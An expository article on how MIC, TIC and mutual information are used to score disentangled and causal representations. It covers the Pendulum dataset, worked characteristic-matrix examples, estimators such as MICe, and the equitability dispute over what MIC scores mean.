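# Information-theoretic measures of disentanglement and causal structure in learned representations

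## What is being compared when a representation is scored?

Representation learning is machine learning that turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, into a short list of numbers that keeps what matters about the data. A representation is disentangled when the factors that vary in the data, such as an object's size and colour, end up in separate numbers. This is hard to judge by eye, so researchers run the network on data whose factors they know and measure how strongly each number depends on each factor. Many of the measures come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. Two of them, the maximal and total information coefficients (MIC and TIC), appear in several papers on networks that are also meant to capture cause and effect.

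### Encoders, codes and decoders

An encoder is a function, nearly always a neural network, that takes an input and returns a much shorter list of numbers. Each number is called a code, or latent dimension, though *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of scoring methods by Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), uses "code" for the whole list. A decoder turns the codes back into an image. If it is trained to make that image resemble the original, the codes must contain the information it needs to do so.

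The variational autoencoder (VAE) is the usual starting point. For each input its encoder returns a probability distribution over the codes, typically a mean and a variance for each one, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β · D(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where x is the input and z the list of codes. The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the input well. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one probability distribution moves away from another; it compares the encoder's output, q(z|x), with a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard normal distribution with independent components. The ordinary VAE has β = 1. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Representation Learning*, suggest that the pull towards an independent prior may be the reason VAEs separate factors at all. A larger β, as in the variant called β-VAE, tends to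 separate them further and to blur the reconstructions. Once training is over, the random draw is only a nuisance, and Shen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning*, take the mean of the encoder's distribution as the representation.

That formula has no term for size or colour, and many different sets of codes can explain the same images equally well. In *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation*, Komanduri, Wu and colleagues (2023) recount a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that no method can disentangle from raw data alone, without built-in assumptions. So one has to check a code against something known rather than assume it means anything in particular.

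### Data with known factors

The known thing is a factor, a quantity that helped to generate the data. Nobody has the full list of factors behind an ordinary photograph, and Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning*, point out that annotating even the factors one can name is expensive. The labels in CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 face photographs, are also crude, marking only whether a person is smiling or not, or bald or not. Synthetic data avoid both problems. A program picks a value for every factor and then draws the image from those values, so each image has exact labels. Shape3D shows an object in a room and varies six factors: the object's size, shape and colour, the colours of wall and floor, and the viewing angle.

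In Shape3D no factor influences another. The Pendulum images, which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, built to test a VAE with a causal graph inside it, are different. Each one shows a pendulum, a light and the shadow that the pendulum casts. There are four factors. Pendulum angle and light angle are the causes, and each of them affects both shadow position and shadow length. The program draws the two angles independently, each from roughly −45 to 45 degrees, and works out the shadow by projection. It produced about 7,000 images, 6,000 of them for training, at 96 × 96 pixels with four channels. An encoder therefore has to boil 36,864 numbers down to a handful. (Yang and colleagues speak of the light's angle in some places and its position in others; the label that they supply is the position of its centre.)

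A simplified version, with parallel rays and a pendulum rod of length 1, shows what kind of equations are involved. Let p be the pendulum's angle from the vertical, l the angle of the light rays, and h the height of the pivot. Then

shadow length = |sin(p − l)| / cos l,

shadow position = h · tan l + sin(p − l) / (2 cos l),

with position measured at the middle of the shadow. Under an overhead light (l = 0), a rod hanging straight down casts no shadow, and a rod at 30 degrees casts one half as long as itself.

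Later papers use the name "Pendulum" for slightly different data, so their scores may not be comparable. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) adds Gaussian noise, and *Structural Disentanglement of Causal and Correlated Concepts* (2024) adds a fifth property, time, correlated with the position of the light. Pendulum is small enough to reason about by hand, but it is also an easy test. Zhu and colleagues object that four factors allow only a very simple graph, and that Pendulum has no nuisance factors, which vary in the image without belonging to the graph. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning* (2025) raises a more basic worry. It tried current methods on a physical apparatus with a controllable light source, polarizers and a camera, and found that some relied on assumptions about how factors turn into images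 that did not hold in the real data.

### Three properties under one word

Disentanglement has no agreed definition. Carbonneau and colleagues break the idea into three properties. Modularity means that each code represents only one factor. Compactness means that each factor is represented by only one code. Explicitness means that the factors can be recovered from the codes. These properties are easy to confuse, and a few made-up encoders for the two Pendulum angles show how an encoder can have some of them without the others.

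| Codes that the encoder returns | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and l | yes | yes | yes |
| p, p³ and l | yes | no | yes |
| 100p + l, with both angles in whole degrees | no | yes | yes |
| p + l and p − l | no | no | yes |
| p without its sign, and l | yes | yes | no |

In the fourth row each code mixes the two angles, but no information is lost, because half the sum of the codes is p and half their difference is l. In the last row the codes keep the angles separate but don't distinguish a swing to the left from a swing to the right. The third row shows that "recoverable" is a matter of degree. Both angles can be recovered from the code, since l never reaches 50 in either direction, but a straight-line fit would give a good estimate of p and a useless one of l. Carbonneau and colleagues regard a linear relation between factor and code as arguably the most desirable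 kind, but add that it makes little sense for a categorical factor, whose values have no order.

People dispute only one of the three, compactness. When a single number encodes an angle that covers the full circle, it has a jump, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are close together on the circle but far apart as numbers. Using the sine and cosine instead removes the jump but makes the representation less compact, which does not seem to be a fault. Yang and colleagues themselves give every Pendulum factor a block of four numbers. Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning*, cite these blocks as one reason for leaving CausalVAE out of their comparisons. They adopt a strict definition from Shen and colleagues, which requires code i to be a one-to-one function of factor i. Only the first encoder in the table meets this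 definition, and it would still meet it with p³ in place of p.

Many older definitions also assume that the factors are statistically independent. In Pendulum, the two angles are independent of each other, but the shadow depends on both. A code that captured shadow length perfectly would therefore also contain some information about the pendulum's angle, even if the encoder had no defect.

### Entropy and mutual information

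To fill in such a table for a real network one needs a number for how much a code depends on a factor. Entropy is the place to start. The entropy of a variable X with possible values x is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and it measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about X before looking. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

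I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after observing Y. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a friend's report of it. If the friend is always right, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the friend always reports the opposite, because reversing the report gives X. If the friend tosses a second coin and reports that result instead, the mutual information is 0. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

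The mutual information between X and Y is zero exactly when they are independent and positive otherwise, so it measures dependence. It is also symmetric in X and Y.

The more familiar Pearson correlation coefficient does not have the first of these properties. It measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line, so it can miss a U-shaped relation. For example, if the light is overhead and the pendulum hangs at −30, 0 or 30 degrees with equal probability, the shadow lengths are 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The correlation between angle and length is exactly zero, because the length increases by the same amount on either side of the center. The mutual information is 0.92 bits. The angle has an entropy of 1.58 bits, and knowing the shadow length reduces this to an average of 0.67 bits, because in two cases out of three the pendulum could be on either side. The correlation can also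 be zero when the light moves. In the simplified equations, reversing the sign of both angles leaves the length unchanged, so if the angles are independent and distributed symmetrically about zero, the correlation between pendulum angle and shadow length is zero over the whole data set. A researcher who relied on Pearson's coefficient would wrongly conclude that pendulum angle, one of the two causes of shadow length, is unrelated to it.

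Codes and angles are continuous, however, and the sum above requires probabilities for discrete values. We have to bin the values or estimate their distribution in some other way, and the result depends on the method we choose. MIC and TIC are two ways of dealing with that choice.

### Causes and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that say how each variable is produced from its causes. Komanduri and colleagues write the equations as

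zᵢ = fᵢ(εᵢ, parents of zᵢ),

where the parents are the direct causes of zᵢ, and εᵢ is noise from outside the model. Draw an arrow from each parent to its child and the result must be a graph without cycles, so that nothing is its own cause. For Pendulum the graph has four arrows, from each of the two angles to each of the two shadow quantities. *Causal Structural Hypothesis Testing and Data Generation Models* (2022) describes the data in these terms. The angles are exogenous, meaning that their values come from outside the model. The shadow quantities are endogenous, meaning that the model computes them, in this case by deterministic non-linear functions.

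Unlike a table of correlations, the equations describe what happens when somebody intervenes. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose the light is initially overhead and the rod hangs straight down, so there is no shadow. Under do(pendulum angle = 30°), the light stays put, the shadow grows to 0.5, and its middle moves to 0.25. Under do(shadow length = 0.5), the shadow grows to the same length, but the rod still hangs straight down because no arrow leads from the shadow to the rod. The resulting picture is legitimate even though it breaks the laws of optics, and Yang and colleagues say their model should be able to produce such pictures, for instance a lit pendulum without a shadow. *CausalVLBench* (2025), a test of causal reasoning for models that read images, states the rule that changing either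 angle changes both shadow quantities but not the other angle, while changing a shadow quantity changes nothing else.

Observing a value differs from setting it. If we observe a shadow of length zero, we can infer that the rod is parallel to the rays, so p = l, but if we set the length to zero ourselves, we learn nothing about the angles, which remain independent of each other. *De-Biasing Generative Models using Counterfactual Methods* (2022) describes the mistake that a network can make here. Correlation has no direction, so a model that has learned only correlations would probably move the sun to match when someone shifts the shadow.

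A score might be used to judge whether the codes carry the factors, or whether they reproduce the causal relations among the factors. Yang and colleagues offer separate evidence on each. They report MIC and TIC between codes and labels for the first, and the learned graph and images decoded after an intervention for the second. Codes can carry the factors without reproducing their causal relations. For example, two networks could each have four codes that match the four Pendulum factors perfectly, and a causal layer that passes values from code to code along a graph. The arrows run from the angles to the shadow in the first network and from the shadow to the angles in the second. Any table of dependence between codes and factors is identical for the two networks. But if the shadow-length code is set to zero and the result is decoded, the pendulum stays where it was in the first network and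 moves in the second.

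## How are MIC and TIC computed?

MIC and TIC are both computed by binning a scatter plot of two variables with many different grids and recording the best score for each grid size in a table. MIC is the largest score in the table, and TIC is the sum of all the scores.

MIC and TIC come from outside neural network research. *Detecting Novel Associations in Large Data Sets* (Reshef, 2011) introduced MIC for data with too many variables to inspect by eye. One example in the paper has 357 World Health Organization indicators, which form 63,546 pairs. A researcher can score every pair with MIC and look at the highest-scoring ones first. *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015) introduced TIC and a faster way to estimate MIC.

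### Filling in the table

In a scatter plot of n images, each image is a point with a factor x on the horizontal axis and a code y on the vertical axis. Drawing k − 1 vertical lines and l − 1 horizontal lines divides the plot into k columns and l rows, so each point has a column number and a row number, both discrete variables. The share of points in each cell serves as its probability, and the usual sum over cells gives the mutual information between column and row.

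Next, move the lines. Keep k and l fixed and look for the positions that make the mutual information as large as possible, and call that value I*(k,l). Large grids have an unfair advantage here, because a 2-by-2 grid can reach at most 1 bit while an 8-by-8 grid can reach 3. To compensate, the computation divides by the most that a grid of that size could reach:

M(k,l) = I*(k,l) / log₂ min(k,l).

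The result lies between 0 and 1. Repeating this for every permitted size, from 2-by-2 upwards, fills in the characteristic matrix. Then

MIC = the largest M(k,l) with k·l ≤ B(n),

TIC = the sum of all M(k,l) with k·l ≤ B(n).

B(n) is a cap on the number of cells. It has the form n^α, and Reshef usually sets α to 0.6. For 1,000 points the cap is then 63 cells, which leaves room for a 2-by-31 grid or a 7-by-9 one, and for 148 sizes altogether. (The 2011 paper requires k·l to be strictly less than B, while the 2015 definition of TIC allows equality. The difference matters only when B is a whole number.)

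MIC and TIC depend only on the order of the points along each axis. Stretching an axis unevenly moves the points, but the grid lines can move with them so that every cell keeps the same points. A code equal to the pendulum's angle p therefore gets the same scores as a code equal to p³.

The division also keeps MIC from jumping when the data change only slightly, as ordinary mutual information can. Suppose x and y are independent and uniform, except that one time in a thousand y is an exact copy of x. Their mutual information is infinite, because the information measured along the diagonal grows without limit as the grid gets finer. With unlimited data, their MIC is 0.001. Reshef and colleagues prove that MIC never jumps in this way, and that any substantially smaller divisor would bring the jumps back. MIC is therefore not an estimate of mutual information, although every entry in the table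 is one before the division.

### Why the number of cells has a cap

Without a cap on grid size, every sample would score 1, including pure noise. If n points have no ties, a grid can give each point its own column and divide the points evenly into two rows at the median of y. The column then determines the row, so the mutual information is 1 bit, and dividing by log₂ 2 gives a score of 1. This works whatever the relation between x and y, because the grid only lists the sample point by point.

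A perfect score on noise doesn't require that many columns, since neighbouring points in the same row can share one. If 1,000 points of noise are split into two rows and read from left to right, the row changes at about every second point, so about 501 columns, or 1,002 cells, are enough. A cap equal to the sample size would therefore allow a random scatter to score close to perfect. A cap of 63 cells limits a two-row grid to 31 columns, which is far too few for such a score.

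According to Reshef and colleagues, MIC computed from a sample approaches its true value, the one it would have with unlimited data, if B keeps growing with n but no faster than n^(1−ε) for some ε above zero. Any α between 0 and 1 satisfies this condition. In a finite sample, though, noise still scores above zero. A random scatter has a MIC of 0.18 in the 2011 paper's comparison of methods.

A cap can also be too low. The documentation of minepy, an open-source library for these measures, includes an example with 201 points on the curve y = sin(10πx) + x, a rising wave with five cycles and no noise. The cap is 24 cells. The curve crosses its median height 11 times, so it lies alternately below and above the median over 12 stretches. In the matrix that minepy's *C API* prints, the score with two rows climbs from 0.11 for two columns to 0.86 for ten and 1.00 for twelve. A cap of 20 cells would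 have given this noiseless relationship a MIC of 0.86. (The page describes the matrix with rows and columns the other way round, but only this reading fits the curve.)

The choice of α is therefore a compromise. In simulations with 500 points, Reshef and colleagues found that large values of α overstate weak relationships and small values understate strong ones. *A New Algorithm to Optimize Maximal Information Coefficient* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) drops the fixed cap and decides when to stop refining the grid with a chi-square test of independence on the cell counts. The paper reports much lower scores for independent variables and unchanged scores for noiseless functions.

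### A parabola worked through

Let x be uniform on [−1, 1] and let y = x², with enough points that we can ignore sampling error. Since y is a function of x, a good measure should give the relationship a perfect score, even though the Pearson correlation is zero.

A 2-by-2 grid captures this relationship poorly. Cutting both axes at their medians, x = 0 and y = 0.25, puts a quarter of the points in each cell, so the mutual information is 0. The best cuts are at x = 0.6 and y = 0.36. The right-hand column then holds 20% of the points, all in the top row. The left-hand column holds 60% of the points in its bottom row and 20% in its top row.

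Before looking at the column, the uncertainty about the row is the entropy of a 60/40 split, which is 0.971 bits. In the right-hand column no uncertainty remains. In the left-hand column the split is three to one, with an entropy of 0.811 bits. The mutual information is therefore

0.971 − 0.8 × 0.811 = 0.322 bits.

Dividing by log₂ 2 = 1 leaves 0.322 as the entry for this grid size.

One more vertical line is enough to capture the curve. With cuts at x = −0.5, x = 0.5 and y = 0.25, the middle column contains half the points, all in the bottom row, and the two outer columns contain the rest, all in the top row. The column now determines the row, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the entry is 1. Adding a third row instead of a third column would leave the entry at 0.322, because y depends on the size of x but not its sign.

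With a cap of nine cells, the whole characteristic matrix has six entries:

| | 2 rows (y) | 3 rows (y) | 4 rows (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 columns (x) | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 3 columns (x) | 1 | 0.631 | over the cap |
| 4 columns (x) | 1 | over the cap | over the cap |

The 3-by-3 grid also gives at most 1 bit, which becomes 0.631 after dividing by log₂ 3. MIC is 1 and TIC is 3.60, an average of 0.60 per entry. If grids are limited to six cells, only the entries 0.322, 0.322 and 1 remain. MIC is still 1, but TIC falls to 1.64 and the average to 0.55. For the straight line y = x, every entry is 1, so its MIC is the same as the parabola's and its average is 1.

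If the pendulum's angle p is uniform, every entry in the table above also holds for p and the length of the pendulum's shadow under an overhead light. In the simplified equations that length is |sin p|, which grows with the size of p just as x² grows with the size of x. The entries are the same because they depend only on the order of the points.

### Searching for the best grid

Trying every position of every grid line would take far too long, and nobody knows an efficient way to compute the original MIC exactly. The 2011 paper instead searches a subset of the grids with a heuristic called APPROX-MIC. The developers of minepy had no source code for it, so they rebuilt it from the published pseudocode. Their *APPROX-MIC Implementation Details* lists the choices they made where the pseudocode was ambiguous.

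The heuristic fixes the horizontal lines so that the number of points in each row is as close to equal as possible, then searches only for the vertical lines. Neighbouring points in the same row form a clump. A line through the middle of a clump can never raise the mutual information, so the search considers only the gaps between clumps. To draw k columns, the search starts with at most c·k clumps, where c is a parameter. If there are more, the program merges some of them.

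The search itself uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem out of stored solutions to smaller ones. This works because the mutual information is

entropy of the rows − Σ (share of points in the column) × (entropy of the rows within the column),

where the sum runs over the columns. The rows are fixed, so the first term is constant, and the program has to make the sum as small as possible. Each column contributes a cost that depends only on where that column begins and ends. To split the first t clumps into i columns, the program tries each possible starting point s for the last column and adds that column's cost to the best split of the first s clumps into i − 1 columns, which it already has in memory. It then exchanges the roles of the two axes and keeps the better result.

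On the parabola, equal rows put the horizontal cut at y = 0.25. The best vertical cut is then at x = 0.5 or x = −0.5, with a mutual information of 0.311 bits. Equal columns put the vertical cut at x = 0, which gives zero mutual information. The heuristic therefore enters 0.311 in the 2-by-2 position, where the true optimum is 0.322. The loss is small here, but there is no theoretical guarantee that the heuristic's answer approaches the true MIC as the sample grows.

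The later estimator, MICe, does have such a guarantee. It relies on the fact that, in the characteristic matrix, adding bins to the axis that already has more of them never lowers the score, because the divisor stays the same and the extra bin can stay empty. The highest scores therefore lie at the edge of the table, where one axis has a few bins and the other has arbitrarily many. When an axis has very many thin bins, the exact positions of its lines no longer matter, so MICe puts an equal number of points in each bin of the finer axis and uses dynamic programming to place the lines on the coarser axis. Reshef and colleagues call the resulting table the equicharacteristic matrix. MICe is its largest entry under the cap, and TICe is the sum of its entries under the cap.

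For the parabola with three columns and two rows, the columns are the finer axis, so their edges lie at x = −1/3 and x = 1/3. The best horizontal cut is then y = 1/9, and the entry is 0.918 instead of 1. With four columns, the edges include −0.5 and 0.5, and the entry is 1. MICe therefore needs eight cells to reach 1, while the original definition needs six, but the two agree with unlimited data and a growing cap. For square grids neither axis is finer, and the 2015 papers break the tie differently. As printed, the definition in *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* makes the x bins equal, which gives the parabola a 2-by-2 entry of 0. The companion paper, *An Empirical Study of Leading Measures of Dependence* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015), makes the y bins equal, which gives 0.311. The tie-break does not affect the limit.

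In practice, researchers also compute MICe with clumps, which makes it much faster than the old heuristic. Its running time grows as n + B^(5/2), compared with B⁴ for the old heuristic. For similar performance, Reshef and colleagues report a 30-fold gain in speed at 500 points and more than a 350-fold gain at 10,000. In their tests with 500 points and 16 shapes of curve, MICe also had a lower median squared error at every level of noise. However, Albanese, Riccadonna and colleagues (2018), in *A practical tool for maximal information coefficient analysis*, found that MICe scored complicated curves too low, which they attribute to the coarse search that clumps produce.

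A reported MIC is therefore incomplete without its settings. By default, minepy uses the old heuristic with α = 0.6 and c = 15. MICtools, which Albanese and colleagues describe, uses MICe with c = 5 and lowers α as the sample grows, from 0.85 below 25 points to 0.40 above 40,000. For the 6,000 images in the Pendulum training set, minepy would allow 184 cells and MICtools 77.

Factors with few distinct values need extra care because a grid line can't separate points with the same value. If a factor records only whether a person is smiling, asking for five equal bins produces only two. Dividing by log₂ 5 would then limit even a perfect code to 0.43. minepy's version of the heuristic instead uses the actual number of bins on the equal-mass axis, so a perfect code can still reach 1.

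### Strength, independence and normalised TIC

MIC is meant to rank relationships by strength, giving similar scores to equally noisy relationships of different shapes, a property called equitability that critics have disputed. TIC is a statistic for testing whether two variables depend on each other at all.

A maximum is a poor choice for testing independence. When the variables are independent, every true entry in the matrix is 0, but entries estimated from a sample lie somewhat above 0 by chance. The largest of 148 such estimates will usually be well above the typical one, so a high MIC is weak evidence against independence. A sum is more stable and uses the evidence in all the entries. In simulations with 500 points, Reshef and colleagues found that tests based on TICe detected dependence better than tests based on MICe with the same settings. Computing TICe takes almost no extra work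 once the matrix has been estimated for MICe.

Reshef and colleagues recommend using both, with TICe as a filter and MICe to rank whatever passes. MICtools implements this in four steps:

1. Shuffle the y values many times (200,000 by default) and compute TICe after each shuffle. Shuffling destroys any relation between x and y, so these values show what chance alone produces.
2. Compute TICe for the real data. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles that scored at least as high) / (1 + the number of shuffles).
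3. Correct the p-values for the number of pairs tested, since among thousands of pairs some will look significant by luck.
4. Compute MICe for the pairs that remain.

The default cap for the TICe steps is only nine cells, whatever the sample size. Albanese and colleagues chose this cap because it works well for detecting dependence in most situations, and they suggest four cells for simpler relationships and twelve for more complex ones.

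TIC can exceed 1. It is a sum over the grid sizes under the cap, and the number of these grows with the sample size, so a TIC of 30 means little by itself. minepy's *Python API* has an option to rescale TIC to between 0 and 1, and its functions for comparing many variables at once return this normalised form automatically. The page does not give the divisor. Since no entry can exceed 1, the natural choice is the number of entries, and normalised TIC would then be the average entry in the matrix, like the averages for the parabola above.

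The same page computes both measures for 1,000 points on the five-cycle wave. Without noise, MIC is 1.0 and TIC is 67.66, an average of 0.46 over the 148 grid sizes. With random noise added, MIC falls to 0.51 and TIC to 28.75, an average of 0.19. Another example shows that independent variables don't score exactly zero, even with a cap of nine cells. It uses 320 draws of unrelated random numbers. Normalised TICe ranges from 0.006 to 0.022 between pairs in one group of variables, and MICe ranges from 0.010 to 0.033 between that group and another.

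The noiseless wave's normalised TIC is less than half the maximum because some grids are too coarse or have the wrong proportions for its shape. A curve that only rises or only falls has no such grids, and without noise it scores close to 1 at every size. Normalised TIC therefore depends on both how noisy a relationship is and how simple its shape is, so a value of 0.46 could come from a noiseless wave or a noisy straight line.

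## Does a higher MIC mean a stronger relationship?

A higher MIC only roughly indicates a stronger relationship. In a large sample, a high MIC rules out a relationship that is mostly noise, but MIC can reach its maximum of 1 even when one variable gives only a crude idea of the other. Statisticians have disputed what its size means since soon after the 2011 paper. The dispute matters for representations because a MIC of 0.9 for one network and 0.8 for another doesn't necessarily mean that the first network's codes follow the factors more closely, though readers will naturally conclude that it does.

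### Similar scores for equally noisy relationships

Equitability matters when a data set contains more relationships than anyone can look into. *Equitability, interval estimation, and statistical power* (Reshef, Reshef and colleagues, 2015) describes a gene-expression data set in which several measures of dependence each found thousands of significant relationships, covering 65 to 75 percent of all pairs. If the measure used to rank them favours straight lines over waves, noisy lines will rank above clean waves, and the researcher may never get to the waves.

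The usual way to measure the noise in a relationship y = f(x) + noise is R², the squared Pearson correlation between y and the noiseless value f(x). R² is 1 without noise and falls towards 0 as the noise increases. Computing it requires knowing f, but an equitable measure would let a researcher estimate R² from the score without knowing f.

Whatever equitability MIC has comes from two steps in its definition: the search for the best grid lines and the division by log₂ min(k,l). In *Equitability Analysis of the Maximal Information Coefficient, with Comparisons*, Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2013) removed each step in turn and rescored the same noisy curves. Without the division, waves scored lower than straight lines, because a wave fits best on a grid with two rows and many columns, where the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit. A straight line can fill many rows and score well above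 1 bit. Without the search, waves of changing wavelength scored too low because equal bins don't fit them.

### An impossibility proof and its limits

The 2011 paper described equitability in words and supported the claim with simulations. Kinney and Atwal (2013), in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*, turned the words into a formula. They call a measure D R²-equitable if, with unlimited data,

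D[x;y] = g(R²[f(x);y]) whenever y = f(x) + noise,

where g is a fixed function that does not depend on the curve f. The noise may vary with f(x) but must not depend on x in any other way. They then proved that only a trivial measure, one that gives every data set the same score, meets this definition.

The proof uses the fact that the same data can count as a noisy version of many different curves. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let y = x². Relative to the curve x², the data have no noise, and R² is 1. But we can also write y = x + (x² − x) and treat the term in brackets as noise. It counts as noise under the definition because it depends only on x, which is now the value of the curve. R² is then the squared correlation between x and x², which is 0.94. D has a single value for these data, so g must be the same at 1 and at 0.94. Other one-to-one curves give other values of R², so by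 the same argument g must be constant.

MIC also fails the definition for a simpler reason. Stretching the y axis unevenly leaves MIC unchanged but changes R².

Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015) make two points in reply in *Theoretical Foundations of Equitability and the Maximal Information Coefficient*. First, the definition lets the noise have any average at each point of the curve, so a noiseless parabola can count as a noisy line. They credit this point to a comment by Murrell and colleagues, "R2-equitability is satisfiable". The proof does not cover ordinary models, in which the noise is centred on the curve. Second, the proof concerns perfect equitability, which they deny ever having claimed for MIC. They had claimed that MIC came closer to it than the alternatives did.

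The wording of the 2013 paper supports them on the second point because it describes equitability as a matter of degree. But Kinney and Atwal say their definition agreed with what the MIC group had told them in discussion. Either way, the proof doesn't show how close MIC comes to equitability under ordinary noise, and the evidence on that so far comes from simulations.

### Self-equitability and the data processing inequality

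Kinney and Atwal propose a different definition, which needs no R². Suppose that y depends on x only through f(x), so that anyone who knows f(x) learns nothing more about y from x itself. For example, a noisy measurement of the shadow's length under an overhead light depends on the pendulum's angle p only through its size, |p|. A measure is self-equitable if, in every such case,

D[x;y] = D[f(x);y].

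The angle and its size would then have to get the same score with the measured length.

This condition follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If y depends on x only through some intermediate variable z, the inequality requires D[x;y] ≤ D[z;y]. Kinney and Atwal compare it to a game of telephone among three children, in which the third child's words depend more strongly on the second child's than on the first's. For mutual information the proof takes one line. The information that x and z together give about y can be added up in either order:

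I(z;y) + I(x;y|z) = I(x;y) + I(z;y|x).

The second term on the left is the information x adds about y once z is known, which is zero here. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(z;y) is at least as large as I(x;y).

By the data processing inequality, D[f(x);y] cannot exceed D[x;y], because f(x) is computed from x. The inequality also implies that D[x;y] cannot exceed D[f(x);y], because y depends on x only through f(x). The two are therefore equal, so mutual information is self-equitable.

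MIC is not self-equitable. A self-equitable measure must stay the same under every reversible transformation of x or y, but MIC does so only when the transformation preserves or reverses the order of the points. For example, suppose x and y both run from 0 to 1, and y falls at a random place in the same half as x. The scatter plot is two solid squares on the diagonal, the mutual information is 1 bit, and MIC is 1. Swapping the second and third quarters of each axis is reversible, so it leaves the mutual information at 1 bit. But the plot becomes a four-by-four checkerboard, and only a 4-by-4 grid captures the whole bit. Dividing by log₂ 4 gives a MIC of 0.5.

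Swapping the quarters back would double the MIC score, even though processing each variable separately cannot create information about the other. MIC therefore also violates the data processing inequality. Distance correlation, an alternative measure based on the distances between points, has the same two defects, as Kinney and Atwal acknowledge.

How much this matters for a representation depends on the factor. An encoder that responds smoothly to an angle cannot perform such a swap, because a continuous one-to-one function of one number either only rises or only falls. It matters more for a factor without a natural order, such as an object's shape, because someone has to number the shapes, and renumbering them can change the MIC between shape and code but not the mutual information.

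### One bit is enough for a perfect score

In another of Kinney and Atwal's examples, noise weakens a relationship without lowering its MIC. They start with y = x, where the mutual information is infinite, and blur the line into four solid squares along the diagonal, which leaves 2 bits. Blurring it further into two squares leaves 1 bit. MIC is 1 in all three cases. For the two squares, a 2-by-2 grid yields 1 bit, the most a grid of that size can yield.

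Reshef and colleagues, who developed MIC, had worked out the same pattern in a footnote. For two squares of unequal size, they find that MIC equals the entropy of the split of points between them. MIC is 0.47 when one square holds 90 percent of the points and 1 when the squares are equal. They defend their choice of divisor on the grounds that a rival formula would have scored every such split at 1. Because of the division, two equal squares can score as high as a line, just as a wave can.

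An encoder's code can therefore get the top score while recording only which half of its range a factor lies in. One such code equals the light's angle plus 100 when the pendulum swings right, and the light's angle minus 100 when it swings left. If the two angles are independent and uniform between −45 and 45 degrees, the scatter plot of pendulum angle against code consists of two solid blocks. The table compares this code with one that copies the pendulum's angle exactly and one that copies it with a uniform random error of up to 4.5 degrees. The last column rescales mutual information to lie between 0 and 1 with a formula that Kinney and Atwal use, 1 − 2^(−2I), where I is the mutual information in bits. All values assume unlimited data.

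| Code | Error of the best guess at the pendulum's angle (root mean square) | MIC | Mutual information | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact copy | 0° | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| copy with error up to 4.5° | 2.5° | 0.93 | 3.4 bits | 0.99 |
| side of swing, mixed with light angle | 13.0° | 1 | 1 bit | 0.75 |

MIC ranks the last two codes in the wrong order. The noisy copy's score drops because some images always lie close enough to a grid line for the error to move them across it. The third code has no images near its boundary, so its score doesn't drop.

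The third code also has a MIC of 1 with the light's angle. The plot of light angle against code is two parallel lines, and four rows are enough to tell which half the light is in. So one code gets a perfect score with two unrelated factors. Reshef and colleagues consider this property desirable when exploring data, because a plot of several superimposed noiseless curves contains a pattern worth finding. This property is undesirable for someone who wants each code to represent one factor.

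With unlimited data, MIC cannot exceed the mutual information in bits, because every entry in the characteristic matrix is a number of bits divided by at least 1. So a MIC of 1 guarantees only that the code carries at least one bit about the factor. TIC does better on this example because it also counts finer grids, where one bit is too little for an entry of 1. With the usual cap on grid size for 1,000 images, the entries for the third code and the pendulum's angle average 0.71 over all permitted grid sizes, compared with 1 for the exact copy. With the cap for 6,000 images, the average falls to 0.62, although the code hasn't changed.

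### Equitability as an interval

After the impossibility proof, Reshef and colleagues redefined equitability as a matter of degree. They ask how precisely one can infer R² from a score when the shape of the curve is unknown. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each curve and each level of R², simulate many samples and find the range that contains the middle 90 percent of the scores.
2. At each level of R², merge the ranges of all the curves.
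3. For a given score, collect every R² whose merged range contains it. The result is the interpretable interval for that score.

The worst-case equitability is 1 divided by the width of the widest such interval. It is 1 for a useless measure, whose widest interval covers every R² from 0 to 1. Worst-case equitability has no upper limit.

One study compared three measures on samples of 500 points from 16 curves, with Gaussian noise in both x and y. MICe, the newer estimator of MIC, scored 2.92, well above estimated mutual information (1.04) and distance correlation (1). But a score of 2.92 corresponds to an interval 0.34 wide, so at the worst point on the scale, two relationships with the same MICe may differ in R² by up to about a third of its range.

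They also proved that this definition is equivalent to one based on statistical tests. In this setting, a test based on MICe can distinguish any two levels of R² with 95 percent power if they differ by more than 0.34, but it may miss smaller differences.

The simulations used the Kraskov method, which estimates mutual information from the distance between each point and its k nearest neighbours. A larger k smooths the data more. The choice of k and the sample size explain much of the disagreement about the simulations. According to Kinney and Atwal, the 2011 paper used at most 1,000 points and k = 6. They repeated its test with 5,000 points and k = 1 and got the opposite result. Mutual information followed R² closely, while MIC depended strongly on whether the curve kept rising or turned back, at least where R² was below about 0.5. They think random scatter in the small samples had hidden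 this bias.

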